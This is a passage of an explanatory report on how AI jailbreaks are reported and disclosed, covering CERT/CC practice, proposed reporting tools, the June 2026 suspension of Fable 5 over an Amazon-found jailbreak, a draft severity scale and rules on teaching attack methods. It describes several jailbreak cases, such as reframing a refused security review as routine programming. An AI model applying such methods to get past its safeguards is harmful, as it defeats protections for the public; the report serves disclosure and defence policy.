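People who learn to attack AI models sometimes find a jailbreak that the developer doesn't know about. In ordinary software, someone who finds a flaw can follow an established routine for getting it fixed and telling the public. AI companies have copied parts of that routine but haven't agreed on how to report a jailbreak, how severe it is or when to publish it. In June 2026 the US government forced one of the world's most capable models offline over a jailbreak that its developer considered minor, and the two sides had no common way to settle who was right.

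### The routine for ordinary software

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw first reports it privately to the software's maker. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many products, the finder can ask the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) to manage the case.

CERT/CC first checks the report and decides whether to help. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy. If it accepts the case, it contacts the software's maker and sets an embargo, normally 45 days, during which everyone involved keeps the details private. Meanwhile, the maker writes a patch, and CERT/CC helps test it and warn other companies that build the same software into their products. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. A week or two before publication, the maker and the finder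 see a draft of the public advisory. On the agreed date, CERT/CC publishes the advisory, with a description of the flaw and instructions for installing the patch.

If the maker never replies, CERT/CC publishes anyway, which gives companies a good reason to reply. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if criminals are already using the flaw, and later publication if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CERT/CC doesn't wait indefinitely for a fix because, in its experience, people who see no responsible route to publication often release the details themselves to force the company to act. The finder stays free to publish at any time, so the arrangement depends more on trust than on contracts.

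### Where jailbreaks don't fit

CERT/CC has tried this routine on jailbreaks. In January 2025 it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), an advisory about a jailbreak that confuses the model about which historical period it is in. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, the finder had contacted OpenAI soon after discovering the jailbreak, but OpenAI referred them to the bounty platform Bugcrowd. OpenAI's bounty there didn't cover jailbreaks. Three months later, CERT/CC published a second advisory, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), about two methods that worked on several companies' chatbots.

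These advisories can alert developers, but users have no patch to install. The developer fixes the flaw on its own servers by retraining the model or changing a safeguard classifier, and users usually can't tell whether it has done so.

A jailbreak is also harder to confirm than a typical software bug, because it may work on one attempt and fail on the next. If a jailbreak works 20 percent of the time, a developer who tries it five times has a 33 percent chance of seeing only failures and may conclude that the report is wrong. Checking a fix takes even more attempts. If the jailbreak then fails 50 times in a row, it could still work up to about 6 percent of the time (at the usual 95 percent confidence level). At that rate, an attacker who can retry automatically would soon get through.

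The finder may not know exactly what to report, either. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said that one model comes in many versions and reaches people through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. To fix a flaw, the developer needs to know which version the finder used and how they accessed it, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

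Someone who finds a jailbreak also has to decide whom to tell. The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models even if they share no code, as some attacks from Gray Swan's concealment contest did. If the finder tells only one developer and publishes after its fix, the other models are left vulnerable. If the finder tells all the affected developers first, more people know about the jailbreak before publication, which has to wait for the slowest developer.

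An embargo also needs an end point, which is often unclear for a jailbreak. Once users install a software patch, published details of the flaw are mostly harmless to them. But a published jailbreak can still help attackers after the developer has blocked it, because they can reword it.

### A common report and a common centre

In 2025, 34 researchers proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI that would cover any harmful behaviour, including bias and bad medical advice, not only security flaws. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarised the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

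The first part is a standard flaw report. It covers the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it, and the company policy that the behaviour violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the researchers also want an estimate of how often the bad answer appears. A developer who tries a jailbreak five times and sees nothing would then know roughly how many attempts to expect.

The second part is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. Many companies' terms of use forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and read strictly, these terms could rule out almost any serious test. Under the proposal, a company would take no legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules for testers. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) adds that the promise should cover account bans. An independent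 researcher is probably more likely to be banned than sued, and a banned researcher cannot check whether a fix works.

A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it, so someone who tests a jailbreak on models from five companies needs one from each. It also can't override criminal law. In many places it is illegal to possess sexual images of children, even as evidence that an image generator produces them, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting forms warn people about this.

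The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software. It would pass each report to everyone affected, including companies that had built products on the model, and set the publication date. For sensitive flaws, it would also handle requests for more time before publication.

People from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, wrote the plan. HackerOne and Bugcrowd run bounties for other companies and would gain business if AI developers opened more of them. Still, the range of organisations makes the proposal hard to dismiss as a complaint from a few outsiders.

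Some of the same researchers then surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, run by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. The shortest form had 7 fields and the longest had 53. Three systems accepted anonymous reports, and nine allowed finders to disclose flaws publicly. The OpenAI and Anthropic systems among those nine are for ordinary security vulnerabilities, so the figure is weak evidence about jailbreaks. Only the forms from CERT/CC and Google included a question about whether the details were already public, which is one of the first things a recipient needs to know.

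FLARE-AI is a free tool meant to address the confusion of having many different forms for reporting AI flaws. The person reporting a flaw first answers three yes-or-no questions about whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual abuse of children. If it involves sexual abuse of children, the process ends and the tool directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory. The tool then produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format and suggests a list of recipients for the person to choose from. One option is CERT/CC, whose staff can contact the affected companies and issue a CVE number, according to *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (Carnegie Mellon University).

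FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting flaws in AI systems, could save people who find them a lot of time. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. But when they released the tool on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. They had improved the form after watching testers report real flaws, but they hadn't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool also can't oblige a company to act on a report.

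A central store of working jailbreaks would be very valuable to a thief, so FLARE-AI doesn't keep copies of the reports. But sending one report to ten organisations still creates ten copies, and this seems hard to avoid, because a company can't check whether a jailbreak affects its model without seeing it.

### No answer, no end date, no second opinion

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that many developers have nobody whose job is to receive jailbreak reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automatic reply. The email included redacted evidence that the company's model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon.

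They also tried the buttons in Google's own products that let users mark an answer as unsafe or report it as illegal. Google doesn't promise to act on either kind of report. Neither option has a place to explain the method behind the answer, which is the essential information. That omission is a more basic problem than one unanswered email, which could be an oversight.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that companies ignore some jailbreak reports partly because they fear being sued. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a written record of known dangers could help a later plaintiff prove negligence. This explanation is plausible, but they have no direct evidence that any company has ignored a report for this reason, and overworked staff would also leave reports unanswered.

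OpenAI and Anthropic require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement when they invite reports of jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to discuss jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. Unlike an embargo, which delays publication, these agreements have no end date. They also leave it unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Silence could therefore do the most harm when a jailbreak works on every developer's models.

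Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the agreements but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Companies could still keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also complain that each company grades the jailbreaks people find in its own model, usually by criteria it doesn't publish. A developer likes to announce that nobody broke its model, so it has a reason to grade strictly. The grading can change the result a great deal, as it did in Anthropic's public challenge. Anthropic described the near misses, so readers could judge for themselves, but participants in a private bounty don't have that protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published criteria and an appeal to an independent expert. A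 company could overrule the expert only if its leaders signed off, and it would have to publish how often it did so.

Both have some stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. Even with personal contacts at these developers, FAR.AI finds that they dispute how serious its discoveries are, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

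### The case for keeping quiet

Companies have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. If Google is right that jailbreaks take a long time to fix, models would often still be vulnerable when a 45-day deadline expired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think some fixes can be quick. Both views could be right about different jailbreaks, and a coordinator could allow more time for the ones that are hard to fix, as CERT/CC already does for software.

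The argument for secrecy is stronger when a jailbreak concerns weapons. People who learn of an unpatched flaw in their software can switch the software off or disconnect it, but they can't do anything comparable about a stranger who uses a chatbot to plan an attack. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would therefore help attackers without giving potential victims a way to protect themselves.

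This is a good reason to withhold the prompt, perhaps forever, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that somebody found a jailbreak, how serious it was and how long the company took to respond. Customers and governments could use that information, and attackers would gain little from it.

Secrecy also protects a model for less time if the method is easy to rediscover. Research by either Barton-Cooper or Gleave (their article doesn't specify which) found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Hiding one prompt from such a collection wouldn't delay a determined attacker for long.

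Competition makes it harder for AI developers to share reports privately. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to their rivals, even when the rivals' models probably have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has an agreement for exchanging such information, but the members haven't said how often they use it.

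### Posting first

Many people skip all of this and post their jailbreaks on X. Some want attention, and some think only public pressure will get the flaw fixed. Others may not know where to send a report. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

Unlike a private report, a public post shows the jailbreak to every developer at once and lets anyone check the claim, but it also shows the jailbreak to attackers. This hardly matters if the jailbreak makes a chatbot swear, but even a few hours of exposure could be serious if it gets a chatbot to give detailed help with weapons. There seems to be no count of how many jailbreaks people post before reporting them, or of how quickly developers fix the posted ones, so it is hard to tell whether public pressure works.

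Public claims can also be hard to settle. Soon after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken it with a method that used several AI agents. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a true jailbreak because it hadn't got past the separate classifiers that guard against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Both accounts may be accurate, since an attacker can get a model to act against its training and still fail to get anything dangerous past the classifiers. No independent party ruled on the dispute, so readers had to judge the claims themselves.

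### The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

A few days after the launch, a private report about Fable 5 caused far more trouble than the public one. Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. It released Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers because Anthropic considered the model's full hacking abilities too dangerous for general release.

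Anthropic didn't claim that the classifiers were perfect. It says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had tested them for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports from Anthropic's own documentation that the UK institute had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Readers of that documentation should have expected more jailbreaks after the release.

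Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak. Fable refused to examine some code for security flaws but cooperated when the researchers presented the task as routine programming, according to Fortune (2026). Its account comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tried the method on published flaws and on code they had planted flaws in, and that the report discussed no new flaws in real software (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026)). Anthropic later said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

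*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak, although Fortune had reported three days earlier that the timing was unclear. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who heard about it the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of other companies' models were a concern. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

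Accounts of the next day, Friday 12 June, conflict. Officials told Axios that they spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that Amodei refused (Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. with a 90-minute deadline and no explanation beyond a "national security threat". Neither side has published a record of the calls.

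The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Under American rules, giving a foreigner access to technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the order covered foreign residents and some of Anthropic's employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everybody. The government had never used export controls to stop a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

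Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that the flaws it exposed were minor and already public. It said other companies' models could find the same flaws, and that if one such jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release anything. Moussouris largely agreed, saying that defenders need AI to do this kind of work and that officials had misread the research. Anthropic itself had chosen to show her the report, but she had relevant experience, having set up Microsoft's first bug bounties and advised the government on export controls. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because the government had never designed these powers for models that people use over the internet.

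The government's position had some basis, though. Anthropic had said publicly for two months that Mythos was too dangerous to release. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*). An official who learned on Thursday that the safeguards had failed couldn't know by Friday how far the failure went. Anthropic's comparison with other models was good evidence that Amazon had obtained nothing special, but weaker evidence that nobody could get more out of the same method.

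Officials may also have had other reasons. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of already using the jailbreak, but Semafor couldn't find out why, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion. Relations were already bad before Fable existed, and earlier in the year the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to a Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The company appears to be SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it to China. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. If the same jailbreak had been found in the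 model of a company on better terms with the government, officials would probably have discussed it with the company for longer before acting.

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 days offline. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

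### What Anthropic changed

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's tests of older and weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Three models, including the free Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot to gain from the result. But anyone with Amazon's report, which the government had, could easily repeat them, and the results match what Moussouris said before Anthropic published them.

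Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases, but Fable now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming as a result. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the three that had found the same flaws. So if Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier did little to keep these particular flaws from an attacker. It may still have been worth training, in case someone could have extended the method to reach abilities that only Fable has. Anthropic probably also needed it to get the model back.

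According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Their assessment of the old safeguards is surprising because the same department had ordered the model's withdrawal.

Anthropic promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to have staff watch its main reporting channels day and night. It also opened a channel on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks, which anyone can use without signing an NDA. Finders may tell other affected developers, and they may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Except that it doesn't pay finders, the channel is close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. They point out that Anthropic still handles biological and chemical jailbreaks under strict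 secrecy, and they attribute the difference to political pressure rather than to the level of danger. Political pressure surely mattered, but the argument for secrecy is also stronger for biological weapons, because software makers can at least repair the flaws that a cyber jailbreak exposes.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less open with the government. People who find jailbreaks may also become less open. A researcher who expects millions of users to lose a product within days of a report might hesitate to send it, though some researchers might welcome that outcome.

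### A scale for severity

Much of the argument over Fable was about how severe the jailbreak was, and there was no agreed way to measure that. For software, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Anthropic is drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only help with cyberattacks. In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable's return, an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

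| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | No further than tools anyone can get | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | On how many tasks or targets does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of target and attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, first or second try |
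| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of it? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain depends on how much a jailbreak adds to the attacker's hacking skill, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak can rate high on one and low on the other, for example if it takes weeks of expert prompting but produces excellent attack code, or if it works for anybody but produces code that a beginner could have found in a textbook. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the results that work.

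The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below it. The assessor may not then lower the level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software or if the developer can't block the jailbreak soon.

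If a jailbreak's capability gain is zero, it is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or public it is, and the other scores are not added. Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging tool that is part of a huge amount of business software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell that month, and assumes that no other tool could. The jailbreak would give an attacker something new and powerful, so the capability gain would be well above zero and the other three scores would count as well. If a jailbroken model produced exactly the same output today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

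This is a sensible way to measure uplift, which is what an attacker gains beyond what was already available. It would also have supported Anthropic's side in June, because the jailbreak would score little or nothing if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. Anthropic drafted the scale just after an expensive dispute over that question, which is a reason for caution. But Amazon is one of its partners in the work, and the idea of measuring against existing tools is older than the dispute.

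A harder problem is that the baseline depends on what other companies release. Suppose the same jailbreak unlocks the same dangerous ability in five developers' models. An assessor of any one model could reasonably rate the capability gain as zero, because the other four offer attackers the same thing. If every assessor does this, none of the developers has to fix anything. To avoid this, the scale would have to compare a jailbroken model with what attackers can get without any jailbreak, and the draft doesn't say this clearly. Its comparison group is "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could include models that need the same jailbreak.

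On the discoverability axis, a jailbreak scores lower when a trusted finder keeps it secret and higher once it is public. This makes sense for deciding how fast to respond, but a company that set rewards by CJS level would pay less to a finder who reported quietly than to one who posted the same jailbreak on X first. A bounty based on the scale would need to leave this axis out.

CNAS proposes different axes. It keeps universality and rates how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people can reproduce the method. It also rates depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for only one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. The CJS draft does not score depth separately, although serious cyberattacks tend to take many steps. CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the rating instead of the developer. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak,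 try it on other companies' models, and then recommend a response, from a small repair to cutting off public access.

Such a process might have settled the Fable dispute in days, because the deciding test was whether other models could do the same. It would also make the government responsible for authorising publication. Under CERT/CC's rules, the finder can always publish, which keeps a slow company or agency from holding up a report indefinitely.

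## Rules on who may learn and use attack methods

Disclosure rules apply only after someone finds an attack. Teachers, contest organisers and AI companies also have to decide who may learn the methods and who may try them on powerful models. University teachers argued about the same questions in ordinary hacking courses long before chatbots existed, and AI courses have borrowed several of their answers.

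### The argument over a virus-writing course

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced an undergraduate course in which students would write viruses, worms and other malicious software. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos said everybody in his field found it "an appalling idea" (Times Higher Education, *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'*, 2003). Two groups of anti-virus professionals argued that students could learn enough from safe programs that show how an infection gets in but can't reproduce (eWeek, *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*). John Aycock, the professor in charge, replied that people who want to stop viruses need to be able to write one (Virus Bulletin, *School without thought*, 2003).

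The university refused to drop the course but added legal safeguards. Aycock spent roughly the first tenth of the course on law, including a guest lecture from a practising lawyer, before any student could use the lab. Students also had to sign an agreement written by the university's lawyers. When Calgary later added a course on spam and spyware, the industry was friendlier. According to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*, the head of one security company said he would rather hire an engineer who already knew how spam and spyware worked.

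*The Ethics of Hacking* (Radziwill, Romano and colleagues, 2015) adds that people will learn to hack whether or not universities teach it, and that the self-taught are less likely to think about ethics. It also lists students who misused such skills, including one at Purdue University who changed his own grades and one in Canada who hacked the national tax agency. These cases don't show that hacking courses lead students to commit crimes. The Canadian had already hacked his school board's computers at 14, and his lawyer argued that he had learned from going unpunished.

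Pike (2013), in *The “Ethics” of Teaching Ethical Hacking*, asked 206 security professionals at three conferences whether universities should teach hacking. All of them said yes, which isn't surprising because their industry needs recruits. More usefully, Pike points out that the teaching also puts students at risk, because they may not realise how badly a conviction would damage their lives. The professionals most often suggested law-abiding peer groups, competitions, public recognition and challenges that get harder as students improve. Pike reasons that students who can win respect legally have less need to seek it from criminals. He didn't test this, but Gray Swan's Arena offers most of what the professionals suggested.

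### What students did outside the lab

The best evidence of misuse comes from studies by a teacher named Trabelsi, reviewed in *Ethical Hacking Pedagogy* (Hartley, 2015). In an anonymous survey, 88 percent of Trabelsi's students admitted deliberately trying to intercept traffic on the university's network, and 70 percent admitted trying to hack into teachers' computers. In a later survey, 85 percent said they had repeated a lab attack outside the isolated classroom network, although 89 percent denied any malicious intent.

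Some students may have been boasting, but the university's records support their claims, because attack traffic aimed at its network switches rose considerably each time the class practised one of the attacks. Most of these students were probably just curious, but that doesn't make breaking into a professor's computer harmless or legal. In *Ethical hacking in information security curricula*, Trabelsi and McCoey (2016) acknowledge a potentially high risk of illegal behaviour but still recommend teaching attacks alongside defence.

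Teachers have mostly tried to control the risk with isolated labs and signed promises. *Training or lab environments for cybersecurity programs at institutions* (Bolton, 2018), written by a university security officer, describes a network confined to particular classrooms. In some labs, students bought their own hard drives and had to remove them after each session. Still, people carried a lot of removable media between the isolated network and ordinary computers, though this hadn't yet caused trouble.

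The promises are often specific. Students who sign Radford University's *White Hat Agreement*, adapted from one by the computer scientist Avi Rubin, agree not to exploit any flaw beyond the course's target accounts or after the exercise ends. They also agree not to sue the instructor or the university, so the agreement protects the university as well as people students might otherwise attack. A separate agreement is better than relying on a general computer policy, which students in one security class hadn't read, according to a survey in Hartley's review.

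Screening gets much less attention. Hartley's review recommends teaching law and ethics but doesn't propose background checks. It cites researchers who distinguish people who hack out of curiosity from people already inclined to crime, but a teacher can hardly tell them apart at enrolment. In *When Good Ninjas Turn Bad*, Cook, Conti and Raymond advise instructors to plan how to limit the damage when a student misuses the training, which seems wise given Trabelsi's figures.

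AI courses have copied the isolated lab, but it protects less when the subject is prompt attacks. A student who learns to jailbreak a practice chatbot can type the same sentences into a commercial one at home, while attacking a network requires the right software and a way onto the network. Students therefore need to understand whose permission they require, a part of the older approach that several AI courses leave out of their outlines.

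Contests have stricter rules of conduct. According to Kahn, a person has to direct every AI agent on Gray Swan's Arena, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. Gray Swan also attacks its own simulated environments to see whether an agent could escape from them, and watches for signs that one has escaped.

### When knowledge favours defence

Whether a lesson helps attackers or defenders more depends on what it contains and who hears it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when published research helps one side more than the other. It was written after OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, where openness often helps. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted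 that those arguments applied to AI.

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would know without publication. Publishing a method gives attackers little if they can discover it themselves or get it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe then consider how well attackers and defenders can use the knowledge. They say the attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a method but not to discover it. Finally, they consider whether defenders have a fix and can distribute it easily.

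Software flaws often meet this last condition, because a maker can write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

A class on jailbreaks meets the first condition fairly well, because most of what it covers is already on public forums and a determined attacker would learn little from it. But Shevlane and Dafoe wouldn't accept the excuse that another course teaches the same material. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise everyone can use the same excuse. The excuse also fails for a jailbreak that the teacher has found and attackers haven't.

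A class is riskier than a paper on the second condition, because a good teacher enables more people to use a method and so brings more of them into the Goldilocks zone. How much harm they could then do depends on what else an attack requires. A fraudster may need only a convincing email, whereas somebody building a weapon also needs materials and practical skill. The class also helps defenders if they have a system of their own to protect. A developer building an email assistant can immediately apply a lesson on indirect injection, while a student who learns to jailbreak ChatGPT can only report the problem.

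The third condition is only partly met. The developer of a closed model can change the safeguards on its own servers and protect every user at once, which is easier than getting millions of people to install a patch. But the change may not stop a reworded attack, and nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded. A company running an agent can at least limit the damage from prompt injection by restricting what the agent can do.

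The case for teaching is therefore strongest when the students build or test AI applications and the attacks are well known, and weakest when a teacher would be giving strangers a new universal jailbreak. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They were thinking mainly of people who use AI to deceive others, for example by imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone. Society can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Jailbreaks are probably easier to deal with than voice imitation, but harder than most software bugs.

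### A ladder of access

Companies and teachers already restrict access more tightly as the target or the tool becomes more dangerous, though nobody designed the system as a whole.

The lowest level is reading an explanation of how prompt attacks work, which anyone can do. The next is practicing on a toy target such as Gandalf, where a successful attacker gets only a password. The third is attacking commercial models with their safeguards switched on. Every model on Gray Swan's public Arena has such safeguards, and contestants don't need a job in security.

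For more sensitive access, the organiser has to trust the person. The private arenas that Gray Swan runs for AI companies sometimes use models without safeguards, so a participant could get a dangerous answer simply by asking. Gray Swan vets these participants as well as binding them to secrecy. Microsoft's version is the External Red Team Alliance, the network of universities and regional experts that Siva Kumar announced in July 2026. Government testers can get even more access to a company's defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving the American and British institutes several early versions of its safeguard classifiers under formal agreements.

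The top level consists of tools that a company shares with nobody, such as GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI decided not to release. This order mostly fits Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, because attackers can easily get the knowledge at the lower levels elsewhere but probably can't get the abilities at the upper levels.

### What Fable 5 allows a student to do

Students may also want an AI model to help them learn hacking. After Fable 5 returned from its June shutdown, Anthropic published the categories that the model's classifiers use for cybersecurity requests. These categories mainly concern the use of Claude to attack other systems, rather than attacks on Claude itself. The distinction is becoming less important for students because AI security courses now also cover the ordinary software around a model.

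Two of the four categories are called "dual use", meaning that the same activity can serve defence or harm.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, spreading malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, red teaming, bug bounties, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic has better controls on access |
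| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Education and certification, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A student can therefore ask Fable how a famous attack worked or revise for the written part of an exam. Getting help with the practical part is harder, because a request for help breaking into a practice machine can look exactly like a request for help breaking into a hospital. Anthropic acknowledges that the difference is context, meaning who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier that processes only the conversation can't check whether a signed contract grants that permission.

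Some harmless questions get blocked too, because Anthropic only lets a request through if it looks very clearly safe. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A larger margin stops more attackers, but it also blocks more harmless questions from students.

Anthropic's treatment of software flaws closely follows Shevlane and Dafoe's first condition, though the company may not have had it in mind. Anthropic wants to let Fable find flaws that other widely available models can find, but block it from finding the very complex ones that usually only top experts could identify. These limits don't affect password games. Anthropic doesn't try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, and publishes those prompts itself.

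### Anthropic's three tiers

*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's generally available models still block most cybersecurity work because the company can't give defenders access without also giving it to attackers. Anthropic's earlier programmes gave Mythos to selected organisations and gave other vetted defenders weaker models with reduced safeguards. In October 2026 it introduced a new version that lets some people get past the blocks. This version has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

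| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
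| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The higher tiers require much more. An organisation applying for Red Team Access must attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must also show that its employer has a serious security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

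Approved users also accept closer supervision. Anthropic normally requires them to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes this as accepting more surveillance in exchange for fewer filters. Every tier still prohibits some uses, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. The programme also keeps the biology safeguards. It lets people use Claude as a hacking tool, which is different from permission to jailbreak Claude.

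### Who gets left out

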